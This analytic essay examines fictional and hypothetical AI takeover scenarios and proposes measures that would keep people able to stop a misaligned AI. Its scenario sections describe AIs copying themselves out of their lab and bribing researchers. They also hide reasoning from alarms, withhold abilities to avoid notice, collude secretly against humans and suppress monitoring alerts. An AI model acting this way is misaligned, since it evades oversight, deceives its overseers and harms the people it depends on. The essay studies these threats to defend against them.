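In AI 2027, people therefore lose control of the decision whether to stop the AI in December 2027, at least a year before it stops needing them. A walkout in the special economic zones in early 2028 would still have halted construction of the robot factories. AI 2027 leaves open whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into anything, so Agent-5 uses only ordinary lobbying and office politics to keep officials from turning against it. AI 2027 suggests the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist. The public relaxes because earlier warnings about AI-made weapons and market crashes didn't come true.

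AI 2027 says little about the workers in the special economic zones. Many of them lost their jobs to Agent-5, and they could have read in a memo leaked from one company's safety team in 2027 that its predecessor was out of control. Yet in 2028 no worker, engineer or inspector in the zones produces evidence that changes anything, which the story assumes without much argument. China might have served as a rival authority, since its leader was frightened enough in November 2027 to offer major concessions for a pause. By 2028, however, his own AI has secretly agreed with Agent-5 that they will support each other against people.

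### Sable and its helpers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a story about an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, Sable copies itself out of Galvanic, the company that made it, and runs in secret on 2,000 chips. Over the next two months its copies befriend lonely people, work as remote freelancers behind computer-generated faces, and run social media accounts through human stand-ins. An intermediary puts robots in a remote barn for it, and some researchers take its bribes.

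Sable needs two groups of people. The first is its helpers. It can easily replace any one of them, so by Mohseni's result none of them has much bargaining power. The second, much larger group keeps the world's power stations and chip plants running. These workers don't know that Sable exists, and they go to work for the same reasons as before.

Sable later causes a pandemic, and nearly everyone depends on a smaller public version of it to design their treatment. Sable can then choose whom to save, including the workers it still needs. In Emerson's terms, people now depend on Sable more than it depends on them, and patients would die if anyone shut down the chips. Robots take over the jobs of people who die. About three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable improves itself into a superintelligence that no longer needs people.

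In a note on the book's website, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that Galvanic's decision to continue despite warning signs is "in a sense, the point of no return". Sable makes itself independent of people only much later. In between, it deals with many people, and the story assumes that none of them reports it in a way that matters. In 2026 a software maintainer refused Mythos 5's code, and AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic. Sable is more careful than those agents were. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes to a video retelling the story, quotes a passage in which Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but doesn't because it would attract too much attention.

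Sable also has the advantage of reasoning in strings of numbers, and its thinking changes until it no longer triggers Galvanic's alarms. The video has Sable reason in text instead, to make it resemble today's models and to show that a takeover might not require a breakthrough. But investigators would find that reasoning easier to read, so discovery is more likely in the video's version.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably not accept that any of this counts against them, because they present the details as illustrations and only the ending as a prediction. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they say that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version, and that Sable could plausibly have gone straight from its first overnight test to superintelligence, skipping the stage with the helpers.

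*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares humanity's position to a game against the chess program Stockfish, which anyone can predict will win without being able to predict its moves. The comparison leaves out dependence. Stockfish needs nothing from its opponent, while Sable, the AI in the book's takeover scenario, relies for three years on power plants that its opponents run. A reader who doubts the leap to superintelligence still needs a reason to think that Sable would stay hidden for those three years.

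### Companies with no schemer

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) tells several stories with no single plotter. A RAAP keeps going if one participant drops out, and it doesn't much matter who performs which step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person hurries to catch up. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one member.

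In Critch's main story, management software becomes good enough to replace managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies work in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing, and eventually they can supply one another with everything they need. Critch calls them the production web. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages. The companies keep expanding until they use up or destroy the farmland, water and air that people need.

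A faster version shows in more detail how people help. A business run by software sets out to build free houses and hires about 100,000 carpenters. Working with robots in teams of ten, they finish 10,000 houses a day. The business then gradually replaces the carpenters with more robots, pays them severance, and reaches 100,000 houses a day. House prices fall, so it gives many homeowners cars and yachts to discourage them from demanding regulation.

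In the main story a whistleblower would have little to leak, because nobody is hiding a plot. Governments learn little from audits about how the companies produce so much, and even the directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. A whistleblower could expose more in the faster version, where some of the software-run businesses publish news sites without revealing who operates them, and armed drones visit some heads of state to press them into giving up nuclear weapons. Governments find it hard to act, because countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. In one version people ask their government to shut the companies down, but it finds no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and the people who need them to survive.

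Critch doesn't say when the last chance to stop the production web comes, but judging by the order of events, it is while human workers still run the factories and few people rely on the companies for food or housing. At that point, though, hardly anyone has a complaint. A carpenter with a well-paid job building free houses, for example, would need unusual foresight to stop working.

The story doesn't adequately account for the companies' owners. Critch describes the companies as roughly trying to maximize production, but shareholders want dividends and don't want to starve. If each company's AI did what its owners wanted, they could tell it to leave the farmland alone. Critch explains that the companies' real goals are opaque products of early training, which means that the AIs at nearly every company are misaligned. Without that misalignment, the story would require that the companies be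 unable to reach a deal that all their owners prefer. Critch also writes that the factories are well defended by the time people are sure of the danger. In the version with the carpenters, the businesses plan fortified sites early on, but in the slower versions it isn't clear who defends the factories or with what.

### A shutdown nobody could agree on

MIRI's essay *Takeover Not Required*, the source of the example of the two investment firms, describes a general trend with no central character. It predicts that people will give AI control of power grids, finance and the internet "willingly and enthusiastically", because it works. In 2016, for example, Google used AI to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Improvements like this soon become normal, and giving them up then looks like a loss. If a hospital saves 100 lives a week before it adopts AI and 200 afterwards, removing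 the AI would mean letting 100 more patients die each week.

The essayist thinks a large shutdown would be nearly impossible to coordinate. For example, according to the essay, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government briefly considered cutting off electricity across the country for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars in lost output and endanger lives, and President Hoover instead led a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights. The plan failed even though it didn't require anyone to believe in a disputed threat or involve other countries.

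The essayist admits that people would accept more disruption to prevent a disaster than to honor an inventor, but says they would first have to agree that the disaster was real. Some experts would always say that the next step was safe. Opponents would also point to the harm the disruption would cause. The essay mentions the 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States, which lasted 29 hours, affected about 50 million people and may have killed as many as 90.

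The Edison example is convincing about how fast people come to depend on a technology, but less so about whether they could stop an AI. Hoover's government considered cutting off everybody's electricity, whereas disconnecting a misaligned AI would mean cutting off the data centers that run it, and the harm would depend on how much else relied on them. A shutdown also doesn't need everyone's consent. In 1920, Berlin's workers stopped the trams and most of the electricity within days, even though other Berliners supported the coup. But they had an event that everybody could see, which the essayist thinks people would lack with an AI.

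The essay does not identify a last chance to stop AI. The essayist writes that it is too soon to shut AI down today, and that later the danger will be too ambiguous for people to agree to do it. Stopping remains physically possible throughout but becomes more expensive every year. The essayist also leaves aside how an AI might build its own power supply and supply chains, so people could in principle go on working for it indefinitely.

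### A bridge or a permanent arrangement

In the first three scenarios, the AI needs human labor only until it is self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. That period lasts one or two years for Agent-5, about three for Sable, and a few for the production web. MIRI's essay comes closest of the four to describing a permanent arrangement, in which people keep doing the work and the AI keeps ruling them.

A temporary arrangement is much easier to maintain than a permanent one, because it has to survive only the leaks, strikes, elections and changes of heart that happen during the buildout. The table shows the AI's chance of lasting if there is a fixed chance each year that people discover what is going on and stop it.

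| Chance each year that people stop the AI | Lasts 3 years | Lasts 10 years | Lasts 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | Almost 0 |

If people have a 5% chance each year of stopping an AI that depends on them, an AI that needs them for three years will probably avoid being stopped, while one that needs them for 50 years very likely won't. So it matters a great deal whether Cotra's estimate of under 10 years of dependence or Lee's estimate of 50 is closer to the truth.

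However, the chance of being stopped may fall each year if people come to rely on the AI for hospitals, wages and housing and become less willing to stop it. Suppose the chance starts at 20% a year and halves every year. The AI then has about a 65% chance of never being stopped, however long it needs people. The arrangement could therefore be permanent, but that depends on people's reliance growing faster than their opportunities to find out. MIRI's hospital and Critch's free houses are reasons to think it might. A bad enough scandal would push the chance of being stopped back up.

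### Whether people would notice and stop it

The next table summarizes how the five questions come out in each scenario.

| | Agent-5 | Sable | Production web | Willing handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Builders, until about 2029 | Power and chips for three years, and helpers it can replace | Workers, for a few years | Not specified |
| Knowledge | A public warning, then reassurance | Almost nobody knows | No plot to expose in the main story, secret news sites in the faster one, and the harm becomes clear late in both | Experts disagree |
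| Motive to keep going | Rivalry with China, high pay | Money, company, later medical treatment | Pay, cheap or free goods | Gains that people won't give up |
| Authority | Officials follow its advice | Officials don't know there is anything to stop | Countries compete for the companies | No body that all sides trust |
| Coordination | The two AIs cooperate against people | Helpers don't know one another | A shutdown would mean civil war | Too little trust |
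| Last chance to stop it | December 2027 | Galvanic's decision to continue | Before people rely on it for food and homes | None named |
| Step assumed without argument | No new evidence from the zones changes anything | No helper's report matters | Nearly all the companies' AIs are misaligned, and somebody defends the factories | A shutdown needs almost everyone's agreement |
| Reliance on people | Bridge | Bridge | Bridge | Possibly permanent |

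The objection that humanity would notice and stop a takeover makes two claims: that people would notice, and that they would then stop it. AI 2027 has the best answer to both for the year 2027. In its scenario, people do notice, and it shows in detail why a divided committee carries on anyway. It leaves the objection open for 2028, when the AI depends on far more people.

The Sable story mainly answers the first claim, by keeping Sable hidden. The secrecy is the story's weakest point, since a single helper who went to the police with good evidence could change the outcome. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that Sable might have become a superintelligence almost at once, this weakness wouldn't matter, because people would have no time to notice and Sable would no longer need anything they could withhold.

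Critch has a strong answer to the second claim, because a government facing civil war with its own citizens may well back down. But that situation arises only if people notice late. MIRI's essay gives good reasons to expect a long and bitter argument about any shutdown, but it doesn't rule out that one country, or the crews at enough data centers, would act before the argument ended.

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough to prevent a takeover. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which most people hold back until they see a real chance of success and then join in quickly. He thinks misaligned AIs would mostly behave well while they waited, and a few incidents wouldn't persuade the world to give up AI. He concedes that if the AIs' intentions became obvious, people could attack or shut down the sites that held most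 of the servers. He expects AIs to look for human allies who would own property on their behalf, so that the authorities would see only a private business and might not understand the threat.

Karnofsky's answer helps the first three scenarios most, because their AIs need the confusion to last only a few years. All three also depend on robots being ready by then. A reader who shares Lee's doubts about robots could accept everything up to that point but would expect the AI to need human workers for decades. None of the four scenarios explains how the AI could keep people working for that long.

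## Keeping the power to refuse usable

If Lee is right that AI will need human workers for decades, governments, companies and unions have time to protect those workers' ability to refuse. If Cotra is right, they probably have less than ten years, and new laws can take several years to pass. Some useful measures are already in force, though they were mostly adopted for other reasons.

### Keeping count of the people an AI needs

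Cotra's map of the AI production stack would be an easy place to start. Cotra suggested first asking how much of the physical work machines already do at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, and at each step of power production. A yearly count of the people needed would show whether their number was falling toward the thousands. It should also record how long each job takes to learn and how long a site's reserves last.

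Nobody seems to have made such a map. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that two senators, one from each party, want better federal data on how AI affects workers, but not on how much AI needs them. A new California law, SB 951, will unintentionally come closer. Starting in January 2027, companies that make mass layoffs because of automation must state which jobs and tasks are being automated. The state will publish summaries, according to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. These notices won't cover a chip factory in Taiwan or a new plant that never hired people.

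A map could also help an AI by showing it which few people to bribe or threaten. A government could publish the totals and keep the details of critical posts secret, but an AI that runs the payroll would already have those details.

### Telling workers who they work for

Since August 2, 2026, the EU has required chatbots and other interactive AI tools to make clear that the user is dealing with AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. An agent that messages people about jobs should fall under this rule, so a European worker who asked whether it was an AI, the question GPT-4 dodged in 2023, ought to get a true answer. The rule is easy for honest developers to follow. But it doesn't help a technician who receives an AI's instructions through a human manager, and a misaligned system might lie whatever its developer intended. Enforcement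 may also be weak, since the unit that evaluates AI models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Banks in most countries already have to find out who owns a company before opening an account for it. Suppliers of chips or robot parts could make the same check before a large order, which would make front companies harder to use. The trade in Nvidia's chips shows how policing buyers can go wrong. Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that American officials investigated it for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case moved to another department. The government put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. Nvidia has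 since said it will make some overseas cloud providers verify where its chips are.

An inspector who knows where a chip is or who owns a company still can't tell whether the owner does whatever an AI advises, so the inspector would also have to ask when the owner last overruled the AI.

### Protecting people who report a danger

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. His refusal put nearly \$2 million of his equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little help. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and building a dangerous AI may be legal.

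| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it protects | Developers' staff who handle serious safety risks | Employees, contractors and suppliers | AI companies' employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over \$1 billion in damage, from one incident, and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | A substantial and specific danger to the public, and breaches of federal law |
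| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force since August 2026 | Still pending in early November 2026 |

SB 53 has some strong protections for employees who report concerns. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, an employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can also block the retaliation while the case continues, which helps employees who can't go a year without wages. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and update their directors every quarter on what comes through it.

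The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the state's fine for retaliation is at most \$10,000, while large developers by definition have revenue of more than \$500 million. The law doesn't protect contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangers. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California State Assembly summary of the amendments. The institute does see an advantage in limiting protection for reports of catastrophic risk to safety staff, who are best placed to judge such risks and so will make better-informed reports.

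The EU protects more people. Its AI Office also runs an inbox where insiders can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). But eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes that the office has three months, or six in exceptional cases, to say what it has done about a report, which is too long for workers who have to decide within days whether to walk out.

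SB 53 could still change. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Congress had passed no law overriding state AI rules by late November 2026. One leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers to disclose risks and report incidents. Without those duties, most of a developer's staff could safely report much less under SB 53. One of the bill's two authors is rewriting it to let stricter state laws stand.

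None of these laws was written for the workers who run the cooling systems. SB 53 doesn't protect a power company's technician in California who sees a danger that breaks no law. Whistleblower laws protect people who warn others, so even a covered employee could lose their job for closing a cooling valve after reporting the danger.

### Paying people who refuse

Unions use strike funds to support members who stop working. The United Auto Workers, for example, paid strikers \$500 a week in 2023. A similar fund or an insurance policy could support people who refuse to serve a misaligned AI, though nothing of the kind seems to exist yet.

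The premium could be small. In the earlier example, a refusal has to last at least 8 weeks, and paying all 10,000 technicians their full \$1,000 a week for 8 weeks would cost \$80 million. If the chance of a refusal is 1% a year (an invented figure), the fair premium is \$800,000 a year, or \$80 per worker.

An insurer wouldn't want to pay whenever its customers decided to stop work, so it would insist on some outside event, such as a regulator's warning. It would also worry about many sites claiming at once. Stopping a widely copied AI might require crews at fifty similar sites to stop work in the same week, and their claims would total \$4 billion. Only a government could comfortably promise that much, and an AI that steered the government could have the promise withdrawn. A union's own fund would be smaller but harder for an AI to cancel.

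### Putting names to orders

American workers can already refuse a task if they reasonably believe it puts them in immediate danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to call an inspector. That right doesn't help the technician at the valve, because the danger is mainly to other people and may be years away. A right to refuse unverified instructions would be more useful, and it wouldn't require anyone to judge the AI's aims. The technician would call a named manager, using a number from a printed list, and wait until the manager confirmed the order and took responsibility for it.

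Having a manager confirm orders takes time, and it fails if the manager confirms everything. A manager who approves 400 orders in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The right to confirmation would work better if it covered only a few kinds of order that are hard to reverse, such as removing the manual controls.

California has started by limiting automated firings. Its "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, takes effect in July 2027. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer "primarily relies" on the system, a phrase the law doesn't define, a person must corroborate the decision with the data behind the system's output or other evidence, such as personnel files. Employers also may not use such a system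 to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against those workers, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*. So an AI manager could not lawfully identify the technicians most likely to start a legal strike and punish them.

It could still promote them. It could also write shift plans that keep certain people apart, which was enough to prevent a refusal in Chwe's example of the four technicians. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have covered promotions and job assignments. He objected that the bill put "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That is a reasonable objection to a law covering every shop and warehouse, but it has less force against a rule covering only power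 stations and data centers.

Congress is considering a more direct measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, which was introduced in July 2026 and would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to shut them down (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support for mandatory kill switches in both parties but describes the timing of any law as uncertain, because different parties control Congress and the White House. A kill switch would not stop copies running outside the developer's control. Someone would also have to be willing to use it, and in the scenario *AI 2027* the committee that could have stopped Agent-4 voted not to.

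### Agreeing on a signal in advance

Technicians who are each waiting for the others to stop work first could agree beforehand to all stop after a particular event, such as a court order or a warning from a named institute. An AI that knows the trigger can try to stay just short of it, but keeping it secret would defeat the purpose, which is for all the technicians to know when to stop. The agreement would still have some value if it forced the AI to behave well enough to avoid the trigger.

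The signal has to travel by a route that the AI doesn't run. Many power companies have their own radio and telephone links for blackouts, and workers could use these if no AI manages them. OpenAI described the July attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI agents can "collaborate through unapproved channels", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Workers who can communicate only through the company's messaging system would be less able to coordinate than those agents were.

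Elected politicians could give the signal too. In November 2026, more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI malfunctions and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus cannot order a shutdown, but a joint statement from both parties would be hard to dismiss as partisan.

A vote avoids the problem of waiting, because the result binds everyone, including those who voted against it. In the 2026 midterm elections, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. Many of those voters were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

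### A power company's plan

Suppose a power company supplies a group of data centers and wants to decide in advance when its staff may refuse an instruction. North American grid rules already require power plants to follow the transmission operator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The company adds three rules of its own, which apply except when delay would endanger the grid.

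| Situation | Who may refuse | Evidence they need | Who backs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can confirm an instruction | Any operator | A call to the named manager on the printed list fails | The company, which promises in the employment contract not to punish the delay |
| Someone orders the removal of manual controls | The chief engineer or any two operators | None about the AI, because the change has to wait 30 days for an outside engineer's opinion | The regulator, which approved the rule |
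| Outsiders warn that the AI in the data centers is misaligned | The duty manager and one operator together | Public warnings from two of three named bodies | The regulator, a clause in the supply contract and a pay fund |

The backing in the last row matters most. The clause lets the company cut off the data centers without owing damages, and the regulator's approval means operators who do so are following a lawful plan, as the Berlin clerks were in 1920. A government under the AI's influence could cancel the approval, but it would have to do so openly, and the staff would have good reason to ask why.

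The company also has to decide how much notice to give. Six hours would let hospitals move their work to other sites, but the AI could use that time to copy itself elsewhere. Hospitals that arranged a backup site beforehand would need much less notice.

### False alarms, abuse and hidden misalignment

Requiring two warnings is a compromise. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in any year each of the three bodies has a 10% chance of issuing a false warning about a loyal AI, and a 50% chance of issuing a correct one about a misaligned AI that leaves traces. Suppose also that the bodies judge independently, and that a false alarm shuts the data centers for three days at a cost of \$20 million a day.

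| Warnings needed | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average yearly cost of false alarms | Chance of catching the misaligned AI in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27% | \$16.3 million | 88% |
| Two | 2.8% | \$1.7 million | 50% |
| Three | 0.1% | \$60,000 | 13% |

The two-warning rule is much cheaper than acting on a single warning, but it misses the misaligned AI half the time. The figures also hold only if the three bodies are independent. If they all rely on the developer's monitoring data, they effectively count as one. In a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general cited the company's own report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

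People could abuse an easy right to refuse. A crew in a pay dispute might pretend to have doubts about the AI, or a rival company might spread a false report to shut down a competitor's data centers. Requiring warnings from outside bodies prevents the first abuse and makes the second harder. Limiting the pay fund to ordinary wages also helps, because then nobody profits from an alarm. A misaligned AI could also set off false alarms, since after a few of them the staff might ignore a real one. The company should therefore investigate every false alarm, including who or what started it.

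The hardest objection is that a misaligned AI may give no sign of being misaligned. The three bodies would then be no more likely to warn about it than about a loyal one, so the chances in the right-hand column of the table would fall to those of a false alarm. Better whistleblower laws wouldn't help if no human had anything to report.

So the company also needs measures that work even when no one suspects the AI. The rule on manual controls is one. Another would be to disconnect each data center for an hour every year, on a date that people choose. At \$20 million a day, that would cost about \$830,000 a year. The drill would show who depends on the data centers and keep the operators in practice. It would also make staff more likely to carry out an order to disconnect, because the order would be familiar.

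Data centers have backup generators, so cutting the grid supply for an hour might not stop any chips. A proper drill would also have to shut down the generators, with the agreement of the data centers' owners, and the plan would have to include the people who deliver the fuel.
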